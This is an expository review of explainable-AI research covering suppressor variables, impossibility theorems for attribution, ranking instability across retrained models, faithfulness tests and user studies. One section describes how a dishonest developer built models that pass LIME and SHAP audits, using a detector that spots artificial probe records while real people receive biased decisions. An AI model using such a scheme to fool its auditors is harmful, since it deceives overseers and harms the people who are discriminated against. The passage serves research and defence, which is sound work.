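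For other nonlinear models, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal. The method starts with a linear proxy model from LIME or a similar method. It then runs the proxy on real training examples, giving more weight to those near the input, and measures how each feature varies with the proxy's output. It uses the proxy's output instead of the true labels because using the labels would explain the task rather than the model.

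The team tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS images, whose class depends on Tetris-like shapes. In some versions, smoothed noise turned background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal's maps were generally closer to the correct pixels than those of other explanation methods. But when the shapes could move and rotate against smoothed noise, PatternLocal did no better than simple edge-detection filters, and sometimes worse. Those filters don't use the model at all, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a method explains the model. The filters failed on brain scans with artificial lesions that lack clear edges.

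The team also tuned each method's settings on a separate set of images to bring its maps close to the known answers. This makes the comparison fair, but someone with real data has no known answers to tune against.

PatternLocal's credits depend heavily on the width of the neighbourhood around the input. Gjølbye and colleagues derive a credit of exactly zero for the suppressor in a small example, but they use the covariances of the whole dataset, and weighting the data towards one input changes those covariances. Suppose the weights in the two-feature example follow a bell curve around the input. With a standard deviation of 1, PatternLocal's formula gives credits of 0.51 to $X_1$ and 0.49 to $X_2$, so it removes almost none of the suppression. With a standard deviation of 10, the credits are 0.83 and 0.17. Detecting the correlation requires a wide neighbourhood, but a strongly nonlinear model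 needs a narrow one for the linear proxy to fit.

PatternLocal also needs representative training data near every input and features that mean roughly the same thing in every example. Gjølbye and colleagues say it therefore suits standardized medical scans better than ordinary photographs.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

A defender of the existing methods can reply that the attribution is correct, because the model does use $x_2$, and that only the inference from the model to the world fails. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, also distinguish the features that influence a model from those associated with the target, and note that most attribution methods are meant to find the former.

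Whether the model "uses" a feature depends on how the feature changes. Editing only the $x_2$ field changes the output, and this is the kind of change that gradients and Shapley values describe. If $X_2$ changes in the world, however, $X_1$ changes by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. Similarly, editing the age on a patient's form changes the predicted risk, but growing older may not, because blood pressure also rises and can offset the effect of age on the prediction.

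Haufe and colleagues' rejoinder is that the purposes for which people want explanations require the inference to the world:

- A doctor who compares the highlighted features with medical knowledge may reject a good model because it highlights a suppressor.
- A scientist looking for the causes of a disease may spend an experiment on a feature unrelated to it.
- A hospital that acts on a counterfactual may change the predicted risk without changing the patient's chances.
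- An auditor may find that a hiring model gives weight to sex and conclude that it discriminates, when the model is in fact subtracting an irrelevant sex difference from another feature. Deleting sex from the inputs could then bring that difference back.

I think the reply succeeds for these cases, but not for every use. A rejected applicant who wants the loan needs to know what would change the model's output, even if it wouldn't change the real risk of default. An engineer deciding which data feeds the system needs would want the same kind of information, and Haufe and colleagues themselves mention developers who want to remove unused inputs. For these purposes, it would be a mistake for an explanation to hide the suppressor.

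### From requirements to methods

Haufe and colleagues turn their call to define the problem before the method into six steps:

1. Find out what information the users and other affected people need.
2. Turn those needs into formal requirements and a defined problem.
3. Design a method that solves the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data for which the correct explanation is known.
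6. Improve secondary qualities such as robustness.

The work on suppressors follows the middle of this list fairly closely, with the statistical association property as the requirement, the Pattern methods as the designs and XAI-TRIS as the test. It also shows how a requirement can go wrong. Haufe and colleagues recommend seeking agreement among people from several disciplines to guard against requirements that don't capture what users meant.

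Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out a difficulty with judging features one at a time. Suppose $Y$ is the product of two independent coin flips, each coded $+1$ or $-1$. (The paper uses 0 and 1, for which the example does not work.) Neither flip alone gives any information about $Y$, but together they determine it. Read strictly, the statistical association property rules out crediting either flip. The small example used to demonstrate PatternLocal has the same structure, and PatternLocal sensibly credits two features that the property would exclude.

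Martin and Haufe propose adding causal knowledge. In their main example, a blood glucose reading depends on whether the patient has diabetes and on how many carbohydrates the patient ate at breakfast. A big breakfast helps explain a high reading, which makes diabetes less likely. Carbohydrates therefore count as evidence against diabetes in ordinary Shapley values, and a reader could wrongly conclude that eating them is good for health.

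The cc-Shapley variant measures how much breakfast would reveal about diabetes if someone had set the glucose value artificially, so that neither breakfast nor diabetes affected it. Breakfast would then reveal nothing, so carbohydrates get zero credit. The two coin flips keep their credit because each is a cause of $Y$.

The formula for cc-Shapley uses the outcome $Y$ rather than a particular model's output, so it explains the world but doesn't answer the auditor's question about the model. It also requires a diagram of which variables cause which. Algorithms can recover such a diagram from data in special cases, but experts often have to supply it. Images are harder still, because a given pixel shows different things in different pictures and so has no fixed place in a causal diagram.

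## What has been proved impossible for feature attribution

An attribution that credits a suppressor correctly indicates that the model uses the feature, but it may not show how the output would change if the feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP, integrated gradients and related methods cannot guarantee better predictions of this change than random guessing. A later theorem shows that when two features carry nearly the same information, no ranking without ties can be correct for every model that the same training procedure might produce.

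### Opposite models with the same attribution

Suppose two models each have a single feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A returns $x$. Model B returns $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2 - x$ above that. Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so by the summation property the feature's attribution is 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature from its input value raises A's output and lowers B's. If the output is a credit score, an applicant cannot tell from this attribution whether to increase or reduce the feature.

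Attributions can also differ when two models behave identically near the input, as A and C do. Model C agrees with A above 0.5 but returns 0.5 for every lower value, and its attribution is only 0.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for almost any question about a model's behaviour near an input. Their theorem covers every attribution method that has both the summation property and linearity. Linearity requires that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does the usual version of SHAP, which fills in absent features with values drawn from the data.

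Suppose a user wants to know how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ and the other features stay fixed. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be two candidate answers, such as a rising line and a falling one. The user applies some rule to the attribution, possibly with the help of a coin, and picks an answer. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of picking $g_0$ across all the models that behave like $g_0$. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of picking $g_1$ across all the models that behave like $g_1$. The theorem states that, for every rule,

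$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a fair coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem requires two assumptions. The baseline must have some probability of falling outside the interval around the input, which is normally true of a baseline of zeros or of the training data. The class of models must also be rich enough to follow $g_0$ or $g_1$ inside the interval and straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this if they use the common ReLU unit, which makes the network piecewise linear. Linear models do not satisfy this assumption, and their attributions do reveal how they behave.

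The proof generalizes the example. For any behaviour inside the interval, the function can be changed outside it so that its average output over the baseline takes any chosen value. The attribution is the function's output at the input minus that average, so it can also take any value. Linearity extends this to many features, because the other features can be given constant functions. A model that follows $g_0$ and a model that follows $g_1$ can therefore have the same attribution. A rule that uses only the attribution must pick $g_1$ with the same probability $p$ for both models, so its specificity is at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$.

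This result concerns guarantees and does not imply that SHAP gives the wrong answer half the time on the models people actually train.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, or advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision. A positive attribution for income does not imply that a higher income would raise the score. The other is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect a diagnosis. A feature with an attribution of zero can still affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

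They also report that for models of the form $ax^n - x$ with a randomly drawn $a$, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. Their proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, but they leave this condition out of the stated result. Without it, the figure can be much lower. For example, with $n = 2$ and a single baseline point of 0.8, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

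The experiments used ten trained neural networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, the researchers moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the change in output with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

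The recourse experiment probably makes SHAP look worse than it is. The researchers predicted that the output would rise whenever the attribution exceeded a cut-off, wherever the input lay. In a linear model with weight $w$, the attribution is $w$ times the input minus the baseline, so it changes sign when the input crosses the baseline. The cut-off rule would do badly on such a model, although dividing the attribution by that difference would recover $w$ exactly. The sign change may explain why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since the difference is then never negative. But people do interpret attributions the way the researchers did, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite published examples.

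### Asking the model directly

Their solution is to define the task and then run the model on changed inputs. For example, one can test whether a higher income would raise a score by entering higher incomes.

For spurious features, this comes with a guarantee if the user knows a limit on how steeply the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the user wants to detect any change of 0.01 in the output as one feature rises by up to 0.05. Any such change makes the output differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of that range. Ten random trials would miss it at most about one time in ten, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that catching over 90% of such changes takes roughly 20,000 runs of the model.

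Their theorem does not cover the version of SHAP based on conditional expectations. Enouen and Liu (2025) proved in *InstaSHAP* that this version passes every test of this kind on a class of models if and only if the models contain no interactions between features. Enouen and Liu allow the user to see the attributions at every input, and for a model with one feature, those values trace out its whole curve. A rejected applicant sees the attribution at only one input, so the result does not conflict with the example of models A and B, which have one feature and therefore no interactions.

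Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model, which has no interactions between features, on the same data as the black box. If it is as accurate as the black box, SHAP can generally be trusted on that task. On a bird-photograph task, the additive model was much less accurate. However, equal accuracy is weak evidence that SHAP can be trusted, because two models can make the same number of errors while computing different functions. A better check, which they also mention, is to fit the additive model to the black box's outputs.

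Dropping the summation property does not solve the problem either. The gradient distinguishes A from B, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend it for sufficiently small changes, but you cannot tell from the gradient how small the changes must be. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* finds that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP and anchors are uninformative when it could be a decision tree of any depth. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not help.

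Different methods need different assumptions to give informative explanations. Gradients need a model with limited slope and curvature, counterfactuals need limited slope, and SHAP and anchors become informative for shallow trees. Limiting slope alone does not exempt SHAP from the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that, under such a limit, SHAP can still give misleading scores to logically irrelevant features.

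### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

So far the model has been fixed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens to a ranking of features when a developer trains the model again. (They describe the earlier theorem as a proof that the summation property and linearity cannot coexist. This is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

Suppose a lender's data contains two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal, perhaps because both record income. Model P computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and model Q computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. They make identical predictions on this data, but SHAP correctly ranks $x_1$ first in P and $x_2$ first in Q. P and Q belong to the same Rashomon set, which contains the models that predict about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence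 of such alternatives.

Caraker and colleagues ask for a ranking with three properties:

- It is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training could produce.
- It is full if it orders every pair of features without ties. (They call this "complete".)

The theorem's only premise is that, for any two features in a correlated group, training could produce two models that rank them in opposite orders. The proof takes four lines:

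1. Let P rank $x_1$ above $x_2$, and let Q rank $x_2$ above $x_1$.
2. A full ranking must choose an order, say $x_1$ above $x_2$.
3. A stable ranking must keep that order for Q.
4. Faithfulness to Q requires the opposite order, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. The full formalization contains 305 theorems, and the main one depends on no assumption except the premise. Writing the formalization also exposed two contradictions in the axioms they had originally used for their other results.

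The conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. If two models rely on different features, no single ranking of features can describe both, whatever method produced it. The practical importance of this result depends on how often models differ in this way. They can differ when two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure does not favour either, because swapping the features in one model then gives another model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking.

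Correlation alone does not make the order of two features unstable, although the paper's subtitle suggests that it does. In data from the company Lending Club, borrowers' ages and the lengths of their credit histories had a correlation of 0.86, but their order stayed stable when the model was retrained, because age was about three times as important. It is unclear how unequal in importance two features must be for their order to be stable. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differed by 0.2, one of the paper's experiments found a flip rate of 48% and another found no flips.

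Lean cannot check whether an assumption fits real models. Gradient boosting adds decision trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. For two correlated features in such a model, Caraker and colleagues derived that the one used first outranks the other by a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The ratio is about 5.3 when $\rho = 0.9$. When they counted how often trained models used each feature, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. The derivation is valid, but it assumes that the first feature captures all the signal the two share, and real trees capture only part of it.

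### How often rankings flip

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of correlated features had one order in at least three models and the opposite order in at least three others. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 93% among datasets with at least 20 features and 35% among those with fewer.

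The paper's introduction describes this result as a change in the "most important feature", but the survey did not measure that, since a swap between the 14th and 15th features would also count. The researchers call the 68% figure conservative because 20 models can easily miss a mildly unstable pair. But a dataset counts if any one of its pairs appears unstable, which can push the figure up. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of meeting the standard, so a dataset with 20 such pairs would qualify about 79% of the time if the pairs behaved independently.

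The flip rate of a pair is the share of models that rank it in the less common order, so it cannot exceed 50%, the reported maximum. In a breast cancer dataset, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the worst perimeter and the worst area, had a flip rate of 48%. Some of the instability in that dataset came from evaluating each model on different patients. With the same test set for every model, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

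The practical effect can still be large. In a simulated lending system with five correlated income features, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for their rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used. US law requires lenders to give such reasons.

Studies of other kinds of models have also found unstable rankings. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature importance rankings from the single best tree and from 10,000 nearly optimal trees. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.69 on the breast cancer data but −0.22 on a bank dataset. Using the best 100 trees instead of the single best raised these figures to 0.91 and 0.64. In *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), scene-understanding models with similar performance had very different feature rankings. On a scale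 from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.32 for one type of model and 0.07 for graph neural networks.

### Averaging over retrained models

Since the three properties cannot all hold, Caraker and colleagues give up the full ranking. Their method, DASH, trains at least 25 models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value in every model, and averages the results across models. These averages are rarely exactly equal, so DASH uses a statistical test and reports two features as tied if the average gap between them is less than 1.96 standard errors. The lender can keep using its original model for predictions.

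On artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. Averaging 25 models worked less well on the two tumour measurements, which still had a flip rate of 30%. The paper reports a rate of zero with 50 models, but this means little because only 50 models were available, so every average used the same ones.

The number of models needed depends on $\Delta$, the true average gap between two features' attributions, and $\sigma$, how much that gap varies between models. Keeping the flip rate to 5% requires about

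$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, which comes to roughly 120 for the tumour measurements. If the true gap is zero, no number of models is enough and a tie is the right answer.

How much a tie matters depends on which features are tied. A tie between monthly and annual income does little harm. But if income is tied with debt-to-income ratio, a rejected applicant does not learn whether earning more or borrowing less matters more. The ranking can still show that the pair outranks, say, length of employment.

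The other drawback is that the average does not describe the model that made the decision. For models P and Q, it gives both features 0.5, which is wrong for both models. If the lender uses P, the decision depended nine times as heavily on $x_1$ as on $x_2$. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that DASH explains what a class of models tends to learn, and for debugging a particular model they recommend its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. But they also recommend the averaged ranking for the reasons lenders give rejected applicants, and those reasons are supposed to concern a particular model's decision.

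They draw a similarly unsupported conclusion about discrimination audits, saying that SHAP can be no better than a coin toss at showing whether a model relies on a proxy for a protected attribute. Two auditors who compute SHAP accurately for the same model will get the same ranking. They may disagree if they examine different retrained versions, but those versions do rely on different features. The finding is a good reason to repeat an audit after every retraining, but it doesn't cast doubt on the audit results for the version in use.

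Averaging is only one way to summarize a Rashomon set. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) reviews methods that report the range or distribution of a feature's importance across the set, or only the feature orderings that hold consistently across it. For P and Q, the lender would learn more from a range of 0.1 to 0.9 for each feature than from a tie at 0.5, because the range shows that equally good models can rely on either one.

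### Whether a trade-off is a repair

The two theorems rule out some common readings of an attribution, but a weaker claim is usually available.

| Claim the theorems do not allow | Claim that survives |
|---|---|
| Income has a positive attribution, so a higher income would raise the score. | The score rose when we ran the model with a higher income. |
| The watermark has an attribution of zero, so it does not affect the diagnosis. | Changing the watermark in these ways did not change the output. |
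| Income matters more than the debt ratio in any good model of this data. | Income matters more in this model, or the two together outrank the other features. |

The faults behind the first column are conceptual, since even exact attributions have them. Accepting the trade-off counts as a repair if the user can do without what is given up. For example, a medical researcher who wants to know which measurements predict a disease has no special interest in any one trained model, so averaging over many models is a real repair. If two measurements tie, the researcher learns that the data cannot rank one above the other.

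An average over models that the lender never used does not solve the problem for the rejected applicant or the auditor, who need to know about the deployed model. They are better off running that model on the changes they care about. Attributions can still suggest which features to test first, but the answer then comes from the tests. The remaining option is to restrict the model itself, for example to a shallow tree or a sum of separate functions, so that its attributions carry a guarantee. This repairs the model rather than the attribution method, and people may be able to read such a model without a post-hoc explanation.

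## How explanations are tested for faithfulness

Even as a list of features worth testing, an attribution is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. Faithfulness is hard to measure because there are no correct explanations to compare with, as Freiesleben and König objected. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore test for effects they would expect if the explanation were faithful. For example, the explanation should change when the model changes, or the model's output should fall when the top-ranked features are removed. Such tests can still pass unfaithful explanations or fail faithful ones.

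### Scrambling the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. A saliency map that stayed the same could not have been showing what the network had learned, because the random weights had erased it.

Plain gradient maps and those from GradCAM, which draws a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, changed when the network's layers were randomized. Maps from Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed, whether it was used alone or combined with GradCAM. Integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the attributions were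 scrambled almost at once. The maps that stayed recognizable looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter.

Passing a randomization check shows only that the map depends on the model's weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that maps of pure random noise score extremely well, because the usual similarity measure depends on how two maps vary together. The measure therefore favours plain gradients, which are noisy.

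A failed test is also ambiguous, because scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backprop clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients when they covered up the highlighted regions and watched the output. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the task as well, since Guided Backprop passed when images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. The 2018 study is still good evidence that a convincing map can depend more on the photograph than on the model.

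### Deleting the top-ranked features

The most common tests delete features one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and record how fast the model's output falls. A steep fall counts in the explanation's favour. Insertion tests start from an empty image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first.

Both need something to put in place of a deleted feature, and this choice can change which method scores best. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 5)$. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$, so the best ranking puts $x_2$ first. Adding the same amount of random noise to either feature changes the output three times as much through $x_1$, so the best ranking puts $x_1$ first. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, find that for linear models in general, zeros favour gradient × input and integrated gradients, while noise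 favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. When they ran deletion tests of more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs, the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement.

The altered images are also unlike the model's training images. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 77% to 0.5%, but a classifier trained on images altered this way reached 64%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the first classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

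Insertion tests rank explanation methods fairly consistently when the replacement changes, which makes these tests look more reliable. But the rankings may mainly reflect how soon each method restores an image similar to the training data. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score accumulates on images far from that data.

Filling the deleted region with realistic content does not solve the problem. If a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them and the test deletes that snow, a generative model will put snow back. For each network, Picard and colleagues instead compute a replacement image that produces zero activity just before the output layer. This removes information while keeping the test images closer to familiar ones than other replacements do, but it does not establish that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is right. It also does not help with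 suppressor variables, which pass deletion tests because removing them brings back the noise they cancelled.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains new networks from scratch on the altered training images. Because these networks were trained on images with blank patches, a fall in accuracy should mean that the deletion removed information.

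"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested retraining after feature removal on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, a ranking that put the 12 useless features first looked good, because accuracy fell quickly as features were removed. With retraining, accuracy held until those 12 were gone, which showed that the ranking was the worst possible one. On three large collections of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random, but ordinary SmoothGrad did not.

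The drawback is that the retrained network is not the one the method explained. If a lender's model uses only the first of two identical income features, a correct explanation identifies the first as important. After that feature is deleted, a new model learns from the second and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is gone, and they delete features in stages to detect a sudden drop in accuracy.

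Smooth maps may do well because neighbouring pixels in photographs largely repeat each other, so removing whole patches leaves fewer copies behind. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing alone brought its own method's maps level with the best performers. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related test. A developer could avoid retraining by training the original model on inputs with missing features, so that deletion is a fair test of it.

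### Data with known answers

Researchers can also build the data themselves, so that they know which features are informative. The XAI-TRIS images are an example, and *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small "unit tests" for attribution methods. Haufe and colleagues recommend such benchmarks but call them a partial validation, since artificial data cannot cover every real setting. The benchmarks are better at exposing faults, because a single counterexample can show that a method is unreliable. In a controlled study that Haufe and colleagues cite, attribution methods highlighted visually striking parts of images even when those parts had been absent from the training data.

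We can know which pixels are informative without knowing which ones a model uses. A network might recognize a shape from one corner, and a correct explanation would then get a lower score for leaving out the rest of the shape.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, avoided this problem by explaining decision trees, whose reasoning anyone can trace. They trained trees on artificial images and treated the pixels that a tree checks to reach a prediction as the true explanation. Four popular faithfulness measures should have given this explanation a perfect score, but even the best was 30% off. They concluded that the measures are not reliable enough for real use. But part of the gap may come from how they defined the true explanation. They weighted each pixel by the tree's impurity criterion, which describes how well a split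 sorts the training data, whereas the measures are based on how the output changes.

### A model built to look innocent

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the strangeness of altered inputs. LIME and SHAP both work by running the model on artificial records, and these are easy to tell from real ones. The attack has three parts:

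- a biased model, which in the experiments decided by race or sex alone
- an innocent model, which uses some harmless feature
- a detector, trained to recognize the artificial records

The combined system applies the biased model to records that look real and the unbiased one to records that look artificial. Real people get discriminatory decisions, but LIME and SHAP mostly test the system with artificial-looking records, so their results mostly reflect the unbiased model.

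The researchers tried this on the COMPAS data, German credit applications and crime statistics for 1,994 American communities, using one harmless feature as a decoy.

| Dataset | LIME: decoy ranked first | SHAP: bias moved from first place | Decisions matching the biased model (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

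The systems built to fool LIME matched the biased model's decisions every time. SHAP was harder to fool. The detector sometimes misclassified real records as artificial, so a quarter of the decisions about communities no longer followed the biased rule. With two decoy features, the attack displaced race as the top-ranked feature in only 67% of COMPAS cases, because SHAP's summation property spreads credit over several features.

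The explanations are roughly right about the artificial records, so drawing more samples would not help, and an auditor who checked the explanations with similar artificial inputs would probably judge them faithful. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. A simpler protection is to compare the decisions for real people of different races, which would have revealed the discrimination in these experiments.

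### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations of image classifiers can reveal such shortcuts when the user does not know what to look for.

Researchers trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognize dog breeds. They added a signal to the training images for one class, either a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the signal only if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class. This check uses no explanation method, so the researchers could tell whether a network relied on the signal without using the explanations they were testing.

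In bone-age images that carried the tag, the maps highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity to an ideal map of the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81. But the maps also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a user who suspected the tag could wrongly reject a sound model. No method reliably detected the blur.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On these images, the similarity between maps from sound and faulty networks was 0.75 for Guided Backprop and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. The paper concludes that the maps would not alert the engineer. That is convincing for Guided Backprop, but the other scores count as weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb. Without a comparison between two sound networks, it is hard to say whether the fault caused those differences.

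The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had no warning gave the faulty classifiers a median of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Explanations therefore made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Participants shown influential training images also gave sound classifiers a 3, so their lower rating of the faulty ones doesn't show that they detected the faults. Among participants who had a warning, only the group using concept activation gave the faulty classifiers a median as low as 2. Concept activation measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

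Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain the evidence even if people cannot see it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple images, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from their explanations alone. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time using saliency maps and 80% to 89% using influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

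This makes it hard to claim that the explanations are uninformative. But the classifier learned from networks with the same planted signal it later had to detect, and an engineer who could assemble such a training set would already know about the signal. LIME succeeded on the newsgroup post because the quirk was a word in the post that anyone could read and check.

### Why the scores do not add up to progress

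Faithfulness scores do not agree well enough to rank explanation methods as accuracy ranked models on ImageNet, and the disagreement would remain even if everyone computed them perfectly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four features and outputs 20. Deleting one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They score three explanations on three measures:

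- Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict these falls. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in output when only the top two features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall when the top two features are deleted. Higher is better.

| Attributions | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
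| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three measures. The first exactly predicts the effect of deleting any single feature, but it comes last on the other two measures because the features interact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" has no complete meaning until someone decides what a reader may infer from the explanation. For example, a reader may want to know which features were sufficient for the decision or which were necessary for it.

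American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the reasons that score best on one particular faithfulness measure, and that the mathematics does not establish that this measure is right for the purpose. The official guidance offers two different comparisons as examples, one with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and one with all applicants.

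No method clearly leads in recent results. *CID* (2025) reports that its new method does significantly better than its rivals on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *VARSHAP* (2025) ranks a new Shapley variant and other methods on nine measures and finds that different methods do well on different measures. Its researchers also adjusted the measures' settings to get a suitable spread of scores. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 review repeats an earlier finding that the measures correlate weakly and that the best method on one is often the worst on another. Because papers use different measures, settings and data, the published scores cannot show whether explanations have become more faithful over time.

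Most faithfulness tests replace parts of an input and run the model on the result, which is also how LIME, SHAP and many other methods produce their explanations. This makes the scores less independent than those in a prediction contest, where the labels do not depend on the competing models. A method can score well because it uses the same replacement values as the test, and both can go wrong on the same unrealistic inputs. Agreeing on one replacement would make scores comparable, but it would not make them correct.

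Planted faults are a better basis for gradual improvement, because researchers can confirm them without using any explanation method. A benchmark could count how many planted shortcuts people find with each method, provided that neither those people nor the methods' developers know in advance which kinds to expect. Rising scores would then be real progress at finding shortcuts, but a lender could not use them to determine whether its refusal notices give the right reasons.

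## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

People who get an AI system's advice with an explanation make only slightly better decisions, on average, than people who get the advice alone. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments. In each, separate groups of people did the same classification task with different kinds of help. People given AI advice with explanations were more accurate than people given no advice by 0.52 standard deviations. But they were more accurate than people given AI advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If accuracy follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 means that a random person with explanations would be more accurate than a random person without them about 52.5% of the time.

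Even this small gain may be an overestimate. In experiments with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. In the four with a high risk, it was 0.28. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or similar example) made no significant difference to the gain.

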